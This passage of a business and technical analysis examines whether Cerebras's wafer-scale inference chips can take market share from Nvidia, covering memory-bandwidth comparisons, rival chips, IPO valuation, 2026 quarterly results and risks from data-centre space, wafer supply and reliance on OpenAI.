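The same decision weakens Cerebras's position, because a customer can now buy GPUs and fast decode from one supplier. *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* (Zuhair) presents the LPX as Nvidia's attempt to beat its competitors at high-speed work. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's real advantage was "never the silicon" but the systems, software and supply chain around it. If Kerravala is right, the LPX only has to be fast enough to keep Nvidia's customers from looking elsewhere, even if a wafer is faster.

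Patel and colleagues add that LPUs alone are uneconomic for serving large numbers of users, which is why Nvidia pairs them with GPUs. The same reasoning applies to wafers, but Cerebras has to get the other chips for such a system from partners, including Amazon and now Nvidia. Nvidia's GPUs will do prefill for some of Cerebras's wafers, so Nvidia can profit from fast inference even when the customer chooses Cerebras.

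Groq also no longer competes with Cerebras independently of Nvidia, a much larger rival. Groq says it will be among the first to deploy the LPX, which makes it a customer for a product developed from its own design.

### How GPUs got faster

GPUs have improved quickly without Groq's help. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4. 3DTested gives its bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, compared with about 16 for eight stacks at the standard speed. Nvidia also added eight-bit arithmetic in the H100 and four-bit in the B200. The table shows how faster memory and shorter numbers raise the bandwidth bound for a 70-billion-weight model, using the shortest floating-point format each GPU supports.

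| GPU | Memory bandwidth | Bits per weight | Upper bound for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 2.0 TB/s | 16 | 14 tokens per second |
| H100 (2022) | 3.35 TB/s | 8 | 48 |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 8 | 69 |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 4 | 229 |
| Rubin (2026) | 22 TB/s | 4 | 629 |

The bound rose 44-fold in six years, with a factor of 11 from faster memory and a factor of four from storing numbers in fewer bits. Over roughly the same period, the bandwidth of a Cerebras wafer only doubled, from about 20 petabytes per second in the WSE-2 to 43.2 in the CS-4. The wafer's bandwidth advantage over an Nvidia GPU therefore fell from about 10,000 times (WSE-2 against A100) to about 2,000 times (CS-4 against Rubin).

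Nvidia is also linking more GPUs together. Patel and colleagues expect a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs and a 576-GPU system that joins eight racks with optical links, though they think Nvidia will make few of the larger systems. Nvidia plans groups of 1,152 GPUs for the following generation, Feynman, which Kerravala dates to 2028.

Bigger groups add bandwidth and memory, but Nvidia's engineers acknowledge in their account of the LPX that with few users, the fixed overhead of combining results can outweigh the time saved by splitting the work. Larger groups should therefore help most with throughput and very large models. HotHardware reports that Nvidia claims the Rubin platform delivers about ten times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Ibarra and colleagues described early samples that achieved about half that gain.

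### What CUDA and supply contracts protect

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. Nvidia and its customers have spent many years building libraries and tools on it, so a company that switches to other chips may have to replace or rewrite much of its software. Patel and Singh give AMD's MI300X chip as an example. AMD rated it at 1,307 teraflops (trillion operations per second), compared with about 990 for Nvidia's H100. In an independent test, the MI300X reached only about 620 teraflops and was slower than the H100 because AMD's software was less mature.

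CUDA matters less when a customer buys inference through an API, because the customer's software sends text to the provider and gets text back, and the customer never has to program the chip. Shtan promises that Nebius's customers will get the LPX through the API they already use, "with no migration to a new stack". He presents this as an advantage of Nvidia's product, but buying through an API makes leaving Nvidia just as easy. A developer can often switch to Cerebras by changing an address and a model name.

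The company that runs the service still has to make each model work well on its chips, so Cerebras has to do this work for its API customers. Tests by He and colleagues showed that GPU-style software runs slowly on a wafer. Patel and Singh similarly warn that Tenstorrent, a chip designer with open-source software, had no production equivalent of the widely used vLLM serving system in early 2026.

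CUDA protects Nvidia more in training, where researchers constantly change their code, and with companies that rent GPUs to run their own programs. A customer like OpenAI has the resources to adapt its models to several kinds of chip, so CUDA protects Nvidia less there.

Nvidia's early memory orders also make it harder for other companies to get enough memory for their own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's memory commitments have risen to $160 billion, and Kerravala writes that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will last until at least the end of 2027.

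That hurts AMD and Google more than Cerebras, whose wafers use no HBM. But Nvidia's LPUs don't use it either, and Samsung makes them, so Nvidia can make more of them without taking TSMC capacity from its GPUs. Cerebras will become more dependent on memory suppliers if it stacks DRAM on its wafers in the CS-6 as planned.

Nvidia can also earn money from customers that design their own processors. Nvidia says its NVLink Fusion programme lets them connect those chips to its networking and use the same racks, cooling and management software.

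### Other rivals

The large cloud companies' chips use HBM, as GPUs do, and have similar speed limits. The table gives the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows for one chip running a 70-billion-weight model at eight bits per weight. A B200's maximum would be 114 tokens per second.

| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth | Upper bound for one user | Competes mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 192 GB | 7.37 TB/s | 105 tokens per second | Cost at large scale |
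| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 70 | Cost |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 76 | Price and memory capacity |

Google can link 9,216 Ironwood chips in one system, so it can serve very large models to many people. Ironwood was also Google's first TPU with built-in eight-bit floating-point arithmetic, which makes inference cheaper. Google has since reportedly split the next generation into separate chips for training and inference. The inference chip, the TPU 8i, shares a large pool of HBM among many chips, which again favours low cost per user over the highest speed for one user.

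Amazon promotes Trainium almost entirely on cost. Patel and Singh report that Amazon claims 30 to 40 percent better performance for the price than comparable GPU services. Amazon also plans to use Cerebras's wafers for decode, which suggests it doesn't expect Trainium alone to satisfy customers who want the fastest answers.

AMD's approach is to offer more memory for less money. Patel and Singh put the price of its older MI300X at $15,000 to $20,000, compared with $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 with less than half the memory. AMD's newer MI355X couldn't reach 200 tokens per second per user in SemiAnalysis's test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it isn't yet a rival to Cerebras at high speeds.

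OpenAI is Cerebras's largest customer, but its own chips will compete with Cerebras's for that business. In October 2025, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of processors designed by OpenAI, about 13 times the capacity OpenAI has ordered from Cerebras. A programme of that size seems intended to lower the cost and increase the supply of ordinary inference, though OpenAI could also apply what it learns from running its models on Cerebras's wafers to its own chips.

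Among the start-ups, SambaNova competes most directly with Cerebras on speed per user. Its SN40L chip combines SRAM, HBM and ordinary DRAM, and 16 of them reportedly run a 70-billion-weight model. In April 2026, SambaNova and Intel announced a system that can use any company's GPUs for prefill and SambaNova's chips for decode. ABI Research reports that they planned to release it starting in the second half of the year, the same period as the LPX.

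Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, has taken nearly the opposite approach to Cerebras. Its AI200 card carries 768 GB of the type of memory used in phones, more than 17 times as much memory as a Cerebras wafer, but has lower bandwidth. Qualcomm is competing on the cost of serving large models to users who can accept slower responses.

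## Can Cerebras take market share from Nvidia?

Cerebras is gaining market share, but from such a small base that its gains would barely affect Nvidia. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $210.8 million. Nvidia probably sells at least $50 billion of data-centre GPUs a quarter, about 240 times as much.

The Nvidia figure is an estimate based on forecasts that Burke published in April for the research firm Futurum. He expected the GPU market to grow from $174.7 billion in 2025 to $385.3 billion in 2029 and put Nvidia's share at 94.4 percent in early 2025. Steady growth of 22 percent a year would make the market about $213 billion in 2026. Burke also puts Nvidia's growth at more than 50 percent, so the real gap is probably wider.

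### The share its targets imply

Cerebras forecasts core revenue of $940–960 million for 2026 and aims to triple it in 2027, which EconoTimes calculates would be about $2.85 billion. The table compares these figures with Futurum's GPU forecast and with the Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts in Cerebras's prospectus, again assuming steady growth between 2025 and 2029.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
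| Cerebras's revenue | $0.51 billion | $0.95 billion (forecast) | $2.85 billion (target) |
| Compared with the GPU market | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Share of the inference spending it could address | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Share of all AI training and inference infrastructure | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Cerebras would double its share of inference spending in a year if it met the 2027 target. But total inference spending would grow by about $43 billion that year, and Cerebras would take less than 5 percent of the increase. Nvidia could lose share to Cerebras and still sell far more chips than the year before.

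A 10 percent share of the inference market in 2029 would require about $29 billion of revenue that year. Cerebras's entire backlog of contracted work, which covers several years, is $26.1 billion.

### What analysts expected

#### A separate market for speed

Burke made this case on 22 April, three weeks before the IPO. He argues that fast inference is a "distinct market category" that needs different hardware, rather than just a premium tier of the GPU market. He calculated that OpenAI could use up its 750 megawatts (MW) within 18 to 24 months if its coding tools grew the way ChatGPT did. He thinks Cerebras could reach the scale of AMD and perhaps, in the long run, Nvidia.

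Burke also cites a Futurum survey in which 11.9 percent of organisations named Cerebras as a preferred supplier of AI chips, compared with 26.4 percent for Amazon's Trainium and 85.1 percent for Nvidia. Respondents could evidently name several suppliers, since the figures add up to more than 100 percent. The survey therefore shows that some organisations are willing to add Cerebras as a supplier, but not that they would replace Nvidia with it.

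The most direct claim that Cerebras has taken business from Nvidia comes from its chief executive, Andrew Feldman. According to Burke, he told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had wanted to keep OpenAI's fast inference business and that "we took that from them." The size of OpenAI's order makes his claim believable, though OpenAI still serves its models on other hardware at ordinary speeds.

#### A lasting niche

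Jan-Erik Asplund of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, sees a narrower role for Cerebras. *OpenAI's side chip*, which Asplund wrote shortly before the IPO, describes the company as capturing the work where delay matters most and GPUs reach their limits. The title implies that most of OpenAI's computing would stay elsewhere. Xie, Nanos and Kan of SemiAnalysis made the technical case for a similar view in May, arguing that the wafer's small memory suits it to serving a few users very fast.

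Even a niche in this market could be large. Five percent of forecast 2027 inference spending would be about $7 billion, more than twice Cerebras's target. So Cerebras could meet its targets for years even if Asplund is right about the niche. The two views differ more on whether Nvidia could lose much.

#### A price that assumed too much

Burke was enthusiastic about the technology but doubted the price. At the $23 billion valuation then under discussion, investors would pay about 45 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, compared with 20 to 25 times for Nvidia, which was already very profitable. He wrote that to justify this price, Cerebras would have to move almost flawlessly from selling hardware to running data centres on a huge scale, a change it had never attempted.

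The valuation then rose much higher, to 78 times 2025 revenue at the IPO price and 131 times at the first day's close, counting only shares outstanding. Barchart's Anushka Dutta wrote after that first day that Cerebras had "a long way to go" before it could contend with Nvidia and AMD. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) warned on 21 April that the company's dependence on a few customers and its exposure to geopolitics were still significant risks.

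#### The banks that sold the shares

Fourteen banks sold the IPO. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS led it, and the others included Mizuho, TD Cowen, Needham, Craig-Hallum, Wedbush and Rosenblatt. The banks received about $150 million in fees. Analysts at such banks usually wait 25 days before publishing on a new stock, so their coverage of Cerebras could begin in early June. Banks keep their analysts separate from their dealmakers, but a bank that hopes to run Cerebras's next share sale has a reason to publish favorable research on the company.

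None of the analysts named above works for these banks. Futurum may have its own conflict of interest, since Burke's article discloses that the firm does or has done paid work for companies he mentions.

The financial data company LSEG compiles average forecasts that normally include those of bank analysts. EconoTimes reports that in November LSEG's average for Cerebras's 2027 revenue was $2.92 billion, slightly more than Cerebras's own target implies. Forecasters on average already expected revenue to triple, so Cerebras would have to exceed that to surprise them.

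### Results since the IPO

Cerebras has reported three quarters since it went public. The percentages in the table are changes from a year earlier.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (GAAP) | $193.4 million (+94%) | $180.1 million (+74%) | $210.8 million (+55%) |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million (+92%) | $209.9 million (+103%) | $230.9 million (+70%) |
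| Cloud and other services (GAAP) | $82.8 million (+178%) | $126.0 million (+281%) | $141.9 million (+265%) |
| Hardware (GAAP) | $110.6 million (+59%) | $54.1 million (−23%) | $68.9 million (−29%) |
| Gross margin (GAAP) | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Net loss | $14.0 million | $450.5 million | About $150 million |

*The third-quarter net loss is an estimate from the reported loss of $0.67 per share.*

Cloud revenue has grown about as fast as believers in a separate market for fast inference would hope. But growth has slowed in a way the year-on-year figures don't show, from 52 percent between the first and second quarters to 13 percent between the second and third. With $26.1 billion of unfilled orders, the slowdown is more likely due to a shortage of finished data centres than a shortage of customers.

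#### Core revenue and GAAP revenue

Core revenue adds back the warrant deduction and leaves out reimbursed data centre costs. Neither item existed a year earlier, when revenue was $135.7 million on both measures. These two adjustments are why third-quarter growth was 70 percent on one measure and 55 percent on the other.

The size of the drop in hardware revenue also depends on the measure. Under GAAP, hardware revenue fell 29 percent in the third quarter. Core hardware revenue, reported as $86 million in Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), fell only about 11 percent. More than half of the GAAP decline therefore came from the warrant deduction rather than weaker sales.

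News reports disagreed on whether Cerebras had beaten expectations. 24/7 Wall St. compared GAAP revenue with the analysts' average forecast of $214.7 million and called it a narrow miss, while Wheatley compared core revenue with the same forecast and called it a clear beat. Wheatley's comparison is better. Cerebras had told analysts to expect core revenue of $214–216 million, so their forecasts were almost certainly for that measure.

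#### Margins

Yicai compares the 20 percent gross margin with an expected 35.7 percent. The comparison may have the same flaw, because Cerebras had guided for a core gross margin of 38–40 percent for the quarter.

Cerebras's GAAP gross profit in the second quarter was $25.6 million, or 14 percent of revenue. Its core gross profit, which adds back $44.3 million of warrant deductions, $15.4 million of pay in shares and some small items, was $85.2 million, or 41 percent of core revenue. The warrants account for about three-quarters of the difference. Because they are a cost to existing shareholders, the core margin overstates the company's profitability.

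The core margin fell too, from 46.5 percent in the first quarter to 40.6 percent in the second. Cerebras had run short of systems for its cloud and was leasing some back from customers who had bought them. According to Webull's summary of the August earnings call, these leases reduced the margin by about five percentage points, which accounts for most of the fall.

#### Losses and the "surprise profit"

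The second-quarter loss is less alarming than it looks because $377 million of it was pay in shares, much of which Cerebras had to record because of the IPO. Pay in shares was still $155.1 million in the third quarter.

Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reports a surprise profit for the third quarter. The profit is an adjusted figure, which EconoTimes gives as 12 cents per share. Under GAAP, Cerebras lost 67 cents per share. Its operations lost money even on the adjusted measure, with Wheatley reporting a core operating margin of −14 percent, or a loss of about $32 million. The rest of the accounts imply about $75 million of other income, probably mostly interest on the cash raised in the IPO, so the adjusted profit seems to have come from that income rather than from the chip business.

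The operating loss was still smaller than Cerebras had predicted. In August it had told investors to expect a core operating margin of about −24 percent.

#### Forecasts

Cerebras raised its 2026 forecast for core revenue from $880–890 million in August to $940–960 million in November. It expects $310–330 million in the fourth quarter, well above the $271 million analysts had predicted, and a core gross margin of 47–49 percent.

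The 2027 target is much more ambitious. To go from $320 million in the last quarter of 2026 to $2.85 billion for all of 2027, Cerebras would have to grow by about 35 percent every quarter and end the year with quarterly revenue above $1 billion. Its fourth-quarter forecast implies 39 percent growth, which is above that rate, but it would then have to sustain the rate for another year. Core revenue grew only 10 percent in both the second and third quarters.

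### The share price

Cerebras sold its shares at $185 in May, and they closed their first day at $311.07. They have since lost most of that value.

Cerebras's shares first dropped in June, falling about 11 percent in after-hours trading when the company warned that margins would shrink for the rest of the year (Quartz, 2026). In August they fell more than 18 percent before the market opened. Reuters' *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) attributes this to missed estimates that raised doubts about whether Cerebras could challenge Nvidia. Cerebras had beaten its own guidance, but investors had hoped for more.

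In November the shares rose about 17 percent after the third-quarter results, and Reuters now described the company as gaining momentum against Nvidia. The rise didn't last. Earnings Feed's *CBRS* (2026) lists a price of $82.67 on 20 November, 55 percent below the IPO price, 73 percent below the first day's close, and less than the roughly $89 that private investors paid at the start of the year.

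At that price, Cerebras's outstanding shares were worth about $18 billion, or 24 times its revenue over the previous four quarters. That is within the range Burke gave for Nvidia in April. Investors still expect fast growth, but they no longer pay a large premium over Nvidia for it.

So far, the analysts who thought the shares were priced too optimistically have been right. The fall in the share price is weaker evidence against the business itself, because Cerebras raised its forecasts while the shares were falling, and worries about AI spending in general also affected the shares.

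### Signs of a market beyond the niche

The results don't yet show whether Cerebras is limited to a niche. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits and high prices for GPUs were creating an opening for Cerebras. If customers buy its wafers because they can't get GPUs, those sales could fall when Nvidia catches up with demand.

A joint system with AMD could be a better test. Cerebras says combining its wafers with AMD's chips delivers up to five times the throughput at the same speed, and it planned to have the system in production by the end of 2026. Five times the throughput would spread the cost of each wafer over many more users and could make Cerebras competitive for customers who care about price as well as speed. The actual gain will depend on how much of the work AMD's chips can take over.

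### What could hold Cerebras back

#### Data-centre space

*Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reports that a lack of data-centre space was already reducing the company's margins in June. Management explained to analysts that Cerebras was renting capacity from others to meet demand while it built out its own data centres (MarketBeat, 2026).

Cerebras replies that it is securing space quickly and that the squeeze is temporary. It had more than 600 MW running or under contract in August and 700 MW by November, all due by the end of 2027. According to Webull, it expected margins to recover once its own systems came online in the fourth quarter, and it aims for more than 60 percent in the long run. The fourth-quarter margin forecast is consistent with a temporary squeeze.

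Meeting the 2027 target depends heavily on the timing of those 700 MW. OpenAI's contract works out at roughly $7–9 million per megawatt per year. If hardware sales stay near their present level, Cerebras needs about $2.5 billion in cloud revenue in 2027. At OpenAI's rate, that would take an average of 280 to 375 MW over the year. Cerebras's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 suggests it was running less than 100 MW.

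Suppose Cerebras starts 2027 with 100 MW and adds capacity evenly until it has 700 MW in December. It would average 400 MW over the year, enough to meet the target. If every site opened three months late, the average would drop to about 270 MW and Cerebras would probably miss the target. By this rough calculation, Cerebras has room for only short delays, and construction in this industry often runs late.

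Selling systems to companies with their own data centres could help Cerebras grow even if its own sites are late. Amazon, for example, plans to install Cerebras's machines in its own buildings.

#### Wafers from TSMC

TSMC makes all of Cerebras's wafers, but at the time of the IPO it had made no long-term commitment to reserve capacity for Cerebras. No other manufacturer could replace it quickly, because Cerebras developed the wiring between dies for TSMC's process. Burke adds that TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre production, which Cerebras uses, to the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia needs.

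Cerebras said in August that it had "secured" the TSMC wafers needed for continued growth, but its announcement didn't give the number of wafers or the period they would cover. It also argues that its design avoids the worst shortages because it doesn't use HBM, 3-nanometre manufacturing or the advanced packaging that joins a GPU to its memory.

That is an advantage over other chip companies, at least until the CS-6 adds stacked memory. The number of wafers is also manageable, since Cerebras needs between 17,000 and 30,000 over about three years to fill OpenAI's whole order, and TSMC makes millions a year. But as a small customer, Cerebras has little bargaining power if TSMC would rather use the capacity for Nvidia.

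Turning wafers into finished systems is a separate bottleneck. Cerebras has added production lines at three contract manufacturers and said its manufacturing capacity would increase more than tenfold in 2026.

#### Money

Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, including some restricted cash. Most of it came from the IPO, which raised $5.55 billion at first and $6.4 billion once the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Cerebras could borrow another $850 million.

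The company had spent little of this by then. In the first half of 2026, its operations used $47 million of cash and it spent $549 million on property and equipment. Filling 700 MW with CS-3 systems would cost much more, about $12.6 billion, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $450,000 in parts per system. With the CS-4, which needs fewer wafers per megawatt, it would cost about $7 billion. These figures exclude rent, staff and the design of new chips.

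Cerebras can probably fund much of its expansion with cash and customers' payments along the way, but perhaps not all of it. Feldman said in November that the company was evaluating ways to finance the growth in demand. Selling shares has become expensive, since raising $5 billion at $82.67 a share would take about 60 million new shares, more than twice as many as at the IPO price. Lenders may be more willing, because OpenAI has to pay for its capacity even if it doesn't use it. But OpenAI only has to pay for capacity that Cerebras delivers, so lenders would also be betting that Cerebras builds on schedule.

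#### Reliance on OpenAI

OpenAI accounts for at least three-quarters of the backlog and can cancel if Cerebras delivers late. If buildings or wafers run short, Cerebras could therefore lose the contract that justifies its spending.

Cerebras answers this concern by pointing to new customers. Besides its agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, it lists the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma and the drugmaker GSK among the users of its inference service. It also works with CrowdStrike on using language models to inspect companies' network traffic for threats as it passes, where a slow model would delay the traffic. This is a promising use of speed outside coding, but Cerebras hasn't said how much revenue the work brings in.

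New customers may have to wait for capacity in Cerebras's cloud. Cerebras must supply OpenAI with 750 MW by the end of 2028 and has lined up 700 MW for all its customers, including OpenAI, by the end of 2027. It can therefore serve many other customers from its own cloud only if it finds more space or delivers OpenAI's share late in the schedule. Wheatley instead infers that others don't have to wait long because so much of the backlog belongs to OpenAI.

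If 2027 revenue has the same customer mix as the backlog, OpenAI would provide about $2.2 billion of the $2.85 billion target. All other customers together would bring in roughly $0.7 billion, about half a percent of that year's forecast inference spending.
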